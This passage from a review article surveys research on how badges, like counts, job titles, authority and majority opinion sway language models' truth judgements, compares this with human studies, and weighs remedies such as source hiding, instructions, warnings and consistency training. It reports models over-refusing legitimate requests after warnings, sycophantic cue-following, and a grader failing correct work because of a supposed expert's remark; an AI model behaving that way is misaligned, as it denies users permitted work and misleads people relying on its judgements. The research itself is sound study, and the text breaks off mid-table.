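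AlDahoul and Zaki sent each commercial model 36,000 requests, but these covered only 800 claims. Repeated requests about the same claims don't replace having more claims, so AlDahoul and Zaki calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the claims, which accounts for how much the results depend on the choice of claims. Bajaj and Tiganj similarly grouped the answers by question in their statistical analysis.

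The relevant sample size is the number of claims in the comparison itself. Huang and colleagues say they avoid drawing conclusions from small overlaps between categories, such as one type of error within one topic. But false videos from organisations are also such an overlap, and there were probably only six of them.

Whether a result is statistically significant can also depend on how many models are tested. AlDahoul and Zaki added a seventh commercial model after analysing the first six, and GPT-4o's job gap was no longer significant once they corrected for seven comparisons instead of six.

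### Ratings, verdicts and probabilities

The same cue can have a large effect on a model's probabilities and almost none on its verdicts. When a friend and another AI model disagreed about a BoolQ question, the four models Bajaj and Tiganj tested changed only about 4% of their answers. Yet when the friend was right, Llama's log-odds moved away from the friend's answer by an average of 2.48. A shift of that size would lower the probability of an answer from 50% to 8%, but from 99.9% only to 98.8%. Experimenters should therefore collect verdicts along with either probabilities or ratings, and decide in advance which measure they will use to draw their conclusion.

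### The smallest test of a badge or a like count

A small study could combine these precautions. It would need about 400 true and 400 false claims on similar topics, all checked by professionals. Each model would judge every claim in five versions:

| Version of the post | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account, 90 likes | Starting point |
| Same post, account marked "verified" | Effect of the badge |
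| Same post, 90,000 likes | Effect of the like count |
| Same post, different star sign | Noise floor |
| Same post, two earlier posts rated false | Positive control |

The account name and follower count would stay the same. The prompt would explain that the badge only confirms who runs the account. The account details and like count would come before half of the claims and after the other half.

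These five versions would show whether the model uses the cues, but not whether it should. The researchers would therefore run all five again with an extra sentence telling the model that badges and high like counts are equally common on true and false claims in this set of posts. This would be accurate, because every claim appears with and without each cue, and it would mean that both cues have a likelihood ratio of 1.

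This makes 8,000 prompts per model, or 16,000 if the researchers ask for the verdict and a rating separately, less than half as many as AlDahoul and Zaki sent. For a model with a d′ of about 1 and a cue that changes 10% of verdicts, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.09 in the criterion (roughly 3 percentage points) or a change of about 0.18 in sensitivity. Detecting effects below one percentage point would take several thousand claims or a more precise measure, such as probabilities.

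If the badge lowers the criterion only when the extra sentence is missing, the model is treating the badge as evidence and can stop when told that it is worthless. If the criterion is still lower by more than the noise floor when the sentence is included, the badge is distorting the model's judgement. The same test applies to the like count. A fall in sensitivity would instead mean that the cue had made the model worse at telling true claims from false ones. If neither measure changes and the positive control works, the confidence interval will show how large a distortion the study could have missed.

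## Whether models inherit these biases from people

Such a test would show whether a badge distorts a model's judgement, but not why. A common explanation is that models inherit their biases from people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) reason that human biases probably enter models because people write the text they learn from and help to train them afterwards.

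The idea that models inherit these biases from people includes three claims: models behave as people do, they do so because they learned from human-produced data, and the same process is at work in both. Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, a person and a model might both trust a post more because of its badge, but the person might be saving the effort of checking it, while the model might have learned that respectful words tend to follow the word "verified". A model could also learn a bias from people's writing that people don't have, because people can describe badges as important without being much influenced by them.

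### How badges affect people

Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, ran two experiments with 748 and 2,041 people. In the larger one, each person saw one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about heavy coffee drinking. The author's name appeared with Twitter's blue tick, the words "Verified account" or neither. The researchers asked how the tweet would affect people's behaviour, for example whether they were now more or less likely to eat at the restaurant, rather than whether it was credible.

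The tweet swayed 53.1% of the people who saw the tick, 53.8% of those who saw the words and 51.2% of those who saw neither. These differences were not statistically significant. An official-sounding name made no significant difference either. People responded much the same to "Mark Shields, MD" as to "Mark Shields", and to a grocers' association as to "The Grocery Couple".

Only 57.1% of people later recalled correctly whether their tweet had shown a verification badge. But the badge had no visible effect even on those who had noticed it.

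Neely and Witkowski (2024), in *Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*, showed 534 social media users in Florida real posts about vaccines by two medical doctors, each either with its verification badge or with the badge edited out. For a post about COVID-19 vaccines, 58.3% of people who saw the badge were confident that the post was accurate, compared with 55.2% of those who didn't. For a post about measles vaccines, the figures were 59.9% and 54.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Trust in public health officials mattered far more. For the COVID-19 post, the odds of being confident were 14 times as high among people who trusted officials a lot as among those who didn't trust them at all.

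These experiments don't rule out an effect of badges. In the Twitter experiment, the 95% interval for the tick includes a rise from 51% to about 58%. Pooling the two vaccine posts gives a rise of about 4 percentage points, with a rough interval from −2 to +10. In OLMo-2, by comparison, a poster's job changed truth judgements by about half a point. Human experiments of this size would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

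People are more likely to believe an account with a verification badge when they have to choose between two similar accounts. Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, showed 1,600 people two contradictory posts from such accounts. In one example, both accounts claimed to be the same police department, and one reported a bomb threat while the other called the reports false. One account, chosen at random, had a badge. The verified account was probably or definitely right according to 43.9% of participants, while 24.1% thought so of the unverified one and 32.1% favoured neither. If the badge had no effect, the first two figures should have been about equal.

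Models show a similar pattern to people. Schuster and colleagues found clear source preferences when models had to choose between contradictory tables, but tests that present a single claim often find small effects or none.

### What people think a badge means

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Account Verification on Social Media*, surveyed 299 Americans in January 2023, soon after Twitter started selling its blue tick. More than half wrongly believed the tick still required proof of identity. Over 80% misunderstood the newer gold and grey ticks for organisations and governments. The researchers also found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a blue tick after the change. A badge can therefore keep its reputation after it has become easier to get and less informative.

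Powers and colleagues found that people took account of what a badge certified once they were told. At first, people answered much the same for Facebook, which checked identity documents, and Twitter, which no longer did. The researchers then gave everyone an invented verification policy and asked again. People were more likely to side with the verified account if the policy required a government ID or admitted only well-known people and organisations. Whether the account had paid for its badge made no difference.

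People also overstate the influence of badges. Vaidya and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people said a verification seal strongly affected whether they found a tweet credible. In their own experiment, only 1.4% of people mentioned the badge when explaining their answer. After the researchers drew attention to it, more than a third of the people who had said the badge hadn't affected them said that it had.

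Language models learn mostly from what people write. Articles and posts about verification badges contain people's opinions of them, including outdated ones, but little direct evidence of how badges affect anyone's beliefs. People who barely react to a badge themselves could therefore teach a model that verified accounts deserve trust, but no experiment has yet traced a model's response to badges back to such text.

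### Likes, shares and upvotes

In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed 628 Americans a simulated feed of 120 posts that included true and false news. Some people saw no counts, and others saw random numbers of likes and shares. Those who saw counts were more likely to share posts with higher numbers, and the effect was about the same for true and false news.

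But people who saw counts were also more selective about what they shared. The published regression implies that they shared about 7.4% of the true news and 4.8% of the false news, compared with 6.4% and 5.4% for people who saw no counts. Epstein and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that counts may make people pay more attention.

An earlier experiment by Avram and colleagues, with more than 8,500 participants, found that high counts strongly influenced engagement with articles from unreliable sites. But every participant saw counts, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have helped. It was also a fact-checking game, and Epstein and colleagues argue that asking people to think about accuracy changes what they share.

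People often share things they don't believe, so these results don't show whether popularity makes a claim more convincing. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested this directly in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* by asking 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines, each with a random level of likes, shares and comments. The level of engagement had no significant effect on the ratings.

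Some participants also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and they gave much higher ratings to headlines it labelled accurate than to those it labelled inaccurate. Part of that gap may be because the headlines labelled accurate were more believable anyway. But if people follow such assessments, a model's mistake about a popular post could mislead people who wouldn't have been misled by the post's popularity.

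In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, with upvote and comment counts either visible or hidden. Neither showing the counts nor their size affected whether people thought a post was exaggerated or misleading. However, all the posts came from the top of that feed, so the experiment couldn't compare popular posts with obscure ones. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40%, although few said its position had influenced them.

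### Comparing people with models

If like counts barely change what people believe, a model that relies heavily on them can't simply be copying people. Copying also doesn't explain why higher popularity counts made models in the Chinese video study trust false videos less, since such counts had no clear effect on people's accuracy ratings of headlines. Channel names made models more trusting, but official-sounding names had no significant effect in the Twitter experiment.

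These comparisons are rough because the people and models saw different material and answered different questions. People can also scroll past a badge, whereas a model processes every word of its prompt. A fairer test would give people and models the same task, as Griffin and colleagues did for repeated statements.

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran such a test on trust in individual people. They gave five models and a group of human participants descriptions of people such as a senior manager, a babysitter or a business owner seeking a loan. The descriptions varied the person's competence, kindness and integrity, as well as their age, gender and religion.

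Trust depended on mostly the same qualities in models and people, but the effects were larger in the models. Describing the manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the average rating by 3.58 points in the models and 1.57 in people. The gaps for kindness and integrity were similar. Age, gender and religion also had stronger and more systematic effects on the models than on people. For instance, some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants.

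In another respect, the models were less biased than people. The human participants tended to assume that someone competent was also kind and honest, which psychologists call the halo effect. The models judged these qualities more independently.

Lerman and Dover didn't test badges or like counts. But if models react more strongly than people to any details a prompt includes about a person, they may also react more strongly to details about an account. A model could then rank sources by trustworthiness in the same order as people do and still give the source too much weight.

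### Tests of 30 biases

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier for 30 biases known from research on people. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a management decision. In the anchoring test, for example, the model decides how much of a budget to assign to a campaign. In one version, it is first asked whether the share should be more than 87%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

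Most of the average scores were positive, which supports the claim that models often behave as people do. Two were strongly negative, meaning that the models leaned the opposite way from people. These scores were for people's tendency to keep things as they are and investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained value while holding on to those that have lost it.

For the bandwagon effect, the 20 models averaged 0.34. (The published average is 0.33, apparently because it includes a baseline that answers at random.) The scores varied enormously, even between models from the same company:

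| Model | Bandwagon score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.08 |
| Mistral Small | 0.01 |

Models from one company probably learn from much of the same text, so a human tendency in that text can't easily explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost four times as high as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Differences in size, post-training or how the models interpreted the question must also matter. A low score also doesn't always indicate good judgement. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.04 but failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests.

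The researchers didn't give the tests to people, so the scores show whether a model shifts in the same direction as people but not whether it shifts as far. For example, the models' average score for the halo effect was clearly positive, yet Lerman and Dover found the effect to be weaker in models than in people. Authority bias isn't among the 30 biases tested, and choosing a budget is a different task from judging whether a claim is true.

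### Models playing social media users

Some researchers use models to simulate people on social media. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, built a copy of the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 simulated users, all based on real users' profiles and run by a small Qwen model. The simulated users read posts about the AI company DeepSeek and could like, repost or quote them.

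Agents in the simulation were far more likely to engage with posts that already had many likes and reposts, which looks like a bandwagon effect. But the counts built up during the simulation, so an especially interesting post would have attracted both the earlier likes and the later ones. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of people by assigning the counts at random. The simulation also recorded only engagement, so it can't show whether popularity made the model more likely to believe a post.

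In most conditions, Peng and colleagues' simulated users also engaged with a smaller share of posts when their feeds were longer. People do this too, and the usual explanation is that their attention is limited. But a model would produce the same pattern without limited attention if it liked one or two posts per feed regardless of length. The researchers warn that human-like output isn't evidence of a human mechanism.

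In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models profiles of survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The profiles included age, politics, trust in science and the people each respondent talked to. Across three surveys, 1,571 people had rated how much they believed false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them.

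The models' answers correlated moderately with the real ones but were much more regular. In this table, a correlation of 1 means that belief and willingness to share rise together perfectly, and the last two columns show how much of the variation in belief the profile could predict:

| Survey | Correlation, people | Correlation, models | Predictable, people | Predictable, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
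| Health, United States | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate, United States | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

Some of this regularity comes from the analysis, because Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before comparing them with those of individual people, and averaging removes random variation. But averaging doesn't explain why the models relied on different information than people did. Who a person talked to helped predict their real answers but had almost no influence on the simulated ones, which depended mainly on attitudes and habits such as trust in science.

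The researchers looked for an explanation in the open training data of the OLMo models. They found passages linking misinformation to trust in science, health literacy and social media use, the same traits that often appeared in models' reasoning. They present this as suggestive, not as proof of a cause. The finding fits the idea that models learn what people write about misinformation better than how people behave.

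The close link between belief and sharing makes the effects of popularity especially hard to study. In the experiments on people, high popularity counts increased sharing but had no clear effect on belief. A simulation in which people share only what they believe could wrongly suggest that high counts increase belief too.

### Whether biases come from pretraining or post-training

Researchers can look for the source of a bias by changing part of a model's training and seeing whether the bias changes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The models' developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of examples, and the fine-tuned models had different biases. The researchers fine-tuned each base model separately on each set.

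The biases depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning examples, which suggests that the examples did not create them. Across 32 biases, including the 30 from Malberg and colleagues, versions of the same base model had more similar scores than versions fine-tuned on the same data. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave a similar result. Repeating the training runs with different random seeds changed the scores only slightly.

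This is good evidence that something fixed before fine-tuning shapes a model's biases. It's weaker evidence that human-written text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Separating these causes would require training the same kind of model from scratch on different texts, which the researchers rule out as too expensive.

Fine-tuning still had large effects, for example on belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether its logic works. In one test of this bias, both base models scored close to zero. After their developers' original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning then brings out or alters.

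In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, made a model change its answer to a question it could answer correctly without the cue. In a model with published training stages, this rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the largest change between any two stages.

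The researchers found only a faint trace of this behaviour in the activations of base models. Post-training made the corresponding direction three to five times stronger, and it then clearly affected the answer. They acknowledge that post-training may also change how a model uses its prompt more generally. A model trained to follow instructions may also give more weight to misleading hints.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues, but *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) suggests how both could be right. Most of the base models in this study already followed cues in plain text. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues, a base model also began to follow cues in the chat format. Base models may therefore look resistant to cues partly because they haven't yet learned to work in the chat format.

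The study also traced the effect of cues to some of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. In three of the five models tested, intervening on eight heads undid most of the changes that cues had caused. Copying some of the base model's weights for these heads into a post-trained model barely altered its tendency to follow cues, which suggests that the heads could already produce this tendency before post-training.

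*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found something similar for Llama 3.1 8B's tendency to agree with an opinion in the prompt. Ten attention heads had more than twice as much influence after post-training as before it. But the researchers picked these ten because they had the most influence in the finished model, which makes the growth look larger than it was. Across all the heads in the early layers, influence grew by about a third.

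Post-training can have different effects on how models respond to opinions, suggested answers, badges and job titles. In OLMo-2, for example, the base model slightly favoured posters who were line cooks, but after SFT it slightly doubted them. If the model had simply absorbed a human prejudice against people in lower-status jobs from its pretraining text, the base model should have doubted them too.

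Models can acquire some biases without copying them from people. For instance, Song and colleagues trained models to prefer an invented shop, for which there was no human preference to learn from.

### The role of human raters

Many developers train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Suppose one answer about a food additive repeats a ministry's statement, while the other explains why a newer study contradicts it. If raters prefer the answer that defers to the ministry, regardless of the evidence, the model will learn to defer as well.

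It is plausible that models inherit these biases from people, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that the final stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of cues. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. The rewards can come from human ratings, but also from another model or an automatic check, so the stronger effect doesn't show that human raters caused it. The change in OLMo-2's response to jobs also happened mostly during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

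Researchers could test this directly by asking two groups of people to rate the same pairs of answers, showing the names of the cited sources to only one group. They would then train one copy of a model on each group's ratings. If only the copy trained on ratings from the group that saw the names became more deferential, the raters' response to those names would be the likely cause.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

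Some of the disagreement is about whether to call these effects "cognitive biases". Psychologists often explain human biases by limited attention or memory, or by motives such as wanting to fit in. Language models learn statistical patterns in text, so on one view, applying the term to a model's response to a verification badge implies a human explanation that nobody has established for models.

Lerman and Dover use the term "emulated trust" and suggest that the models' orderly ratings may come from consistently matching descriptions to scores, rather than from forming beliefs about a person the way people do.

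A bias can be a pattern of error, whatever causes it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, although it has no thoughts about anyone's weight. Learning from statistical patterns doesn't rule out bias either. People learn from experience that doctors are usually right about medicine, and may then trust a doctor too much on another subject. If a model makes the same kind of error, someone relying on its verdict needs to know about it, even if the cause is different.

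This reply works only if the test can identify an error. The bandwagon score used by Malberg and colleagues counts any shift towards the majority as bias, although a majority's opinion can be good evidence. The error is much clearer in the case of the grader that confirmed the transfer of all 200 customer records and then failed the work because of a supposed expert's remark, which can fairly be called "authority bias".

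Calling a bias "cognitive" in the human sense also requires evidence about the process that produces it. Finding the attention heads that carry a cue's influence helps explain how a model works, but doesn't show whether people's minds work similarly. Better evidence would be that an effect appears or disappears under the same conditions in people and models. In Griffin and colleagues' repetition experiment, the effect disappeared under the same condition in people and in GPT-3, even though only the people had to rely on memory.

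## Ways to reduce the influence of cues

Developers who want a model to give less weight to badges, shop names or repeated posts can hide the cue, tell the model to disregard it, provide better evidence, or train the model to respond differently. Any of these methods can go too far. A model that ignored who posted a claim would no longer be misled by an impressive channel name, but it would also ignore an account's record of false posts. A fair test of a method therefore includes cues that point to the right answer as well as cues that point to the wrong one.

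### Hiding the source

The simplest remedy is to remove the source from an item before giving it to the model. When Song and colleagues hid all names and web addresses in search results, preferences shrank by about 6 points in each direction, but probably more than half of a typical preference remained.

Part of the remaining preference may reflect better items or clearer descriptions. The model may also still recognise the site, since a product title can follow a shop's usual pattern even without the shop's name. Rewriting every result to the same template would help separate these explanations, because any preference that was left would probably come from the items themselves.

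Khan and colleagues found a similar result with the news articles from AllSides. Showing the outlets' names strengthened a skew against right-leaning articles, which suggests that hiding the names would reduce the skew but not remove it.

Hiding the source also removes evidence. In the Chinese video study, it would have removed channel names that improved the models' judgements overall. In the study by AlDahoul and Zaki, it would have hidden the two earlier posts rated false. Some claims, such as "I was censored", can't be checked without knowing who made them. A model that can't see where two matching reports came from will also find it harder to tell whether one is a copy of the other.

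A developer could hide only the details that shouldn't matter, such as a poster's job, and keep the record of checked posts. AlDahoul and Zaki point out that changing how a model interprets a detail may work differently from hiding it. For example, if removing the status direction from OLMo-2's activations closed the job gap, the model could still receive the whole profile.

### Telling the model to disregard the cue

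Instructions are easy to add, but they have a poor record. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of a repeated table more than the effect of two different users agreeing, which is desirable because a second user can add evidence that a repeated table doesn't. But in most cases the models still didn't return to the ranking of sources they had without repetition.

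Khan and colleagues told models choosing between news articles not to favour any source. This had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Instructions to pursue a particular goal worked much better. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. It may be easier to get a model to apply a stated criterion than to ignore a cue.

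Song and colleagues tried two instructions on agents choosing between products whose listings often lacked a price. One stated that a product's web address had no relation to its price. The other stated that the dispreferred shop usually sells cheap products. This is how often the agents chose the preferred shop:

| Agent | No instruction | Address unrelated to price | Other shop usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
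| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tülu-3 8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The first instruction had almost no effect. The second lowered the preference by 7 to 23 points, but it replaces one assumption with another, which is false if the other shop isn't cheap. The equivalent in fact-checking would be to tell a model that unverified accounts are usually accurate.

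Adding the missing price barely changed Qwen's preference, while the second instruction lowered it by 22.5 points, which suggests that the instruction does more than correct a guess about prices. It may simply have given the other shop a new advantage. Using the instruction also requires the developer to know in advance which shop the agent disfavours.

### Resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones

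An instruction that makes a model harder to mislead can also make it harder to correct. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured both effects in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that a group of other AI models had all given a different answer. Resistance is the share of correct answers that the model kept when the group was wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrected when the group was right.

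Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of changing the prompt while still asking for an immediate answer. Every change that raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the strongest published method, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five prompts themselves to avoid this trade-off, instructing the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. That prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. In signal detection terms, the instructions mostly moved the threshold for accepting the group's answer and didn't improve discernment.

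Whether Reflection helps therefore depends on how often the group is right. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly on its own. When the group is wrong, Reflection saves about 0.75 × 7.9 = 5.9 correct answers per 100 questions. When the group is right, it prevents about 0.25 × 15.3 = 3.8 corrections per 100 questions. These effects balance if the group is right 5.9 / (5.9 + 3.8) = 61% of the time, assuming the group is equally reliable on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't. With a more reliable group, the model would do better without the instruction.

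Reasoning step by step before answering was the one exception, but only for some questions. On 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 points. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither by much. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, but a person who knew only the written rule for dividing them classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

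Many claims on social media are closer to the recall questions. A model can't work out Connecticut's take on slot machines by reasoning, so it has to look it up. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search to help in such cases, but they haven't tested this. The fictional scenarios give some support, since most models there followed a trusted record. But evidence doesn't help if the model disregards it, as some graders did in favour of a supposed expert.

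### Warnings about misinformation

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether a warning helps models tell false notices from legitimate ones or just makes them more suspicious of both. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, such as announcements of changed schedules or payments, and paired each with a legitimate one. Five models rated each notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools.

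A short warning beforehand made all five models better at distinguishing false notices from legitimate ones in their ratings, and significantly reduced harmful actions in four. However, it could also sharply reduce completion of legitimate requests. With the warning, the share of harmful requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out fell from 29% to 7%, but its completion of legitimate requests fell from 89% to 48%. Longer messages with examples of misleading content and refutations worked no better than the short warning.

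Better credibility ratings also didn't guarantee better actions. When given no warning, the models acted on 27 to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Correcting only these ratings may therefore not help much if an assistant can make payments or send messages.

Training had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to refuse false notices and act on legitimate ones, then tested them on real scam messages and false claims. Harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% in Llama 3.1 8B, which still acted on almost as many legitimate requests as before. In Gemma 2 9B, harmful actions fell from 87% to 16%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 98% to 84%. The protection was weaker when the researchers didn't ask for a credibility rating first, and the trained Llama model carried out 71% of the harmful requests. The training targeted false messages in general,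 so these results don't show whether it would make the models react less to a badge or a follower count.

### Training a model to disregard repetition

Schuster and colleagues developed a training method specifically for the problem of repeated tables. It starts with two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a fixed teacher and a student that learns.

1. The teacher reads two contradictory tables, one from a newspaper and one from a person, and gives a probability for each answer.
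2. The student reads the same two tables and gives its own probabilities.
3. The student then reads a version in which one of the tables, chosen at random, appears twice.
4. Training adjusts the student so that both sets of its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, has a part for each of the student's prompts:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

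D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first part keeps the student's original answers when nothing is repeated, and the second keeps those same answers when something is repeated.

In an invented example, the teacher gives the newspaper's version a probability of 70%. The student also gives it 70% without repetition, but only 40% when the person's table appears twice. The first divergence is 0, and the second is

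0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18,

so the loss is 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.15. A student that learned to disregard sources altogether and always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.08. Only a student that answers 70% both times reaches zero.

The researchers trained the student on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 fictional subjects, then ran 200 more steps with only the first part of the loss to restore more of the original preferences. They tested it on the other 361 subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources, neither of which had appeared in training. They also added a prompt telling the model to consider the sources' credibility, so the results reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt.

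When an agency's table competed with one that had no source, the method reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept about 72.5% of its preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the agency competed with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, but the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so the method didn't just preserve the model's original preference.

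The method also passes on the teacher's preferences, so if the teacher trusts agencies too much, the student learns to do the same. The test doesn't show whether the student gives enough extra weight to a second, independent source.

Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would be easier, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this would work in their simple setting. Duplicates are harder to identify in real search results, because their wording may differ. Deleting matching reports without checking their sources could also remove independent confirmation.

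### Rebalancing the training examples

Song and colleagues used DPO to weaken existing preferences for a shop. Before this training, three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 53.7 to 62.7% of the time when the products were equally good. The researchers then trained them as in the experiment with invented shops, putting Amazon's name on the better product in exactly half of the pairs so that the name did not indicate which product was better. Afterwards, the models chose Amazon 49.7 to 51.9% of the time.

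The training pairs have to be balanced, or the bias can reverse. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it just 17.7 to 25.3% of the time afterwards, a stronger bias against Amazon than the original bias towards it. Even balanced training may make some choices worse. If Amazon's products really are better on average, its name is useful when a listing leaves out important details, but balanced training teaches the model to disregard it. The test used only equally good products, so it couldn't detect this problem.

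### Consistency training

Schuster's method is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied two versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trains the model to repeat the answer it gave without the cue when the cue is present. The other trains the model's internal activations to match with and without the cue. Both made the model less susceptible to irrelevant cues. Because the model trains on its own answers, developers don't have to keep a set of example answers up to date. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added a version that matches the model's attention patterns.

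Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared these three versions and a fourth, which uses reinforcement learning, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cue was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. All four versions made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. This isn't surprising, since a model can meet each version's training goal by ignoring the cue. Changing one version's training targets to reflect whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened its effect on both kinds of suggestion.

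The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, the versions that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong suggestions. This could matter for fact-checking, because some systems describe the account before the post and others after it. Varying the position during training improved protection against suggestions at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the protection against those at the start.

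Using the model's own answers as training targets can also reinforce its existing mistakes. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models that already tended to agree with users do so even more.

### Making the cue useless during training

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers instead of asking for consistent ones. They gave models two-option exam questions with a true or false claim that most people chose a certain option. The majority was right exactly half the time, so its choice was no evidence of the correct answer (a likelihood ratio of 1). A correct answer always earned a reward. When the majority was wrong, the model received a bonus for answering correctly or a penalty for following the majority. It received no bonus for agreeing with a majority that was right.

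These are Qwen3 4B's results on 432 questions from subjects that weren't in the training:

| Cue | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Majority backs the right answer | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Majority backs the wrong answer | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Authority backs the right answer | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Authority backs the wrong answer | 73.1% | 75.6% |

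Accuracy with a wrong majority rose by 13.2 points, but much of that gain came from answering better in general, since accuracy without any cue also rose by 7.4 points. The difference in accuracy between a right and a wrong majority is a better measure of the cue's influence. It shrank from 13.7 points to 8.6, so the majority still mattered, but less.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the resistance carries over to appeals to authority, which the model never saw in training. But it didn't carry over in Qwen3 4B by the same measure. The difference between right and wrong authorities went from 9.4 points to 12.3, a change small enough to be due to chance. The evidence from Llama 3.2 3B is more encouraging, since its accuracy when an authority backed the wrong answer rose from 19.9% to 38.3%, while its accuracy without a cue rose by only 3.4 points.

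The majority had to be right in half of the training examples. When the researchers trained Qwen3 4B only on wrong majorities, it became much better at resisting them, but it also began to reject right ones because it had learned to treat a majority's choice as evidence against an answer. When a majority backed the right option, the share of its answers that stayed the same fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

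Training the model to imitate good examples worked less reliably. After supervised fine-tuning on explanations that resisted the majority, the model's reasoning included phrases about thinking independently in 89% of a sample of 50 answers, but it checked anything in only 12%. A developer who judged this training by reading such explanations would overestimate how well it worked.

### Truth judgements and selection

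The remedies have been tested on quite different tasks:

| Remedy | What the models had to do |
|---|---|
| Hiding names and addresses | Select products, places to stay, papers or news articles |
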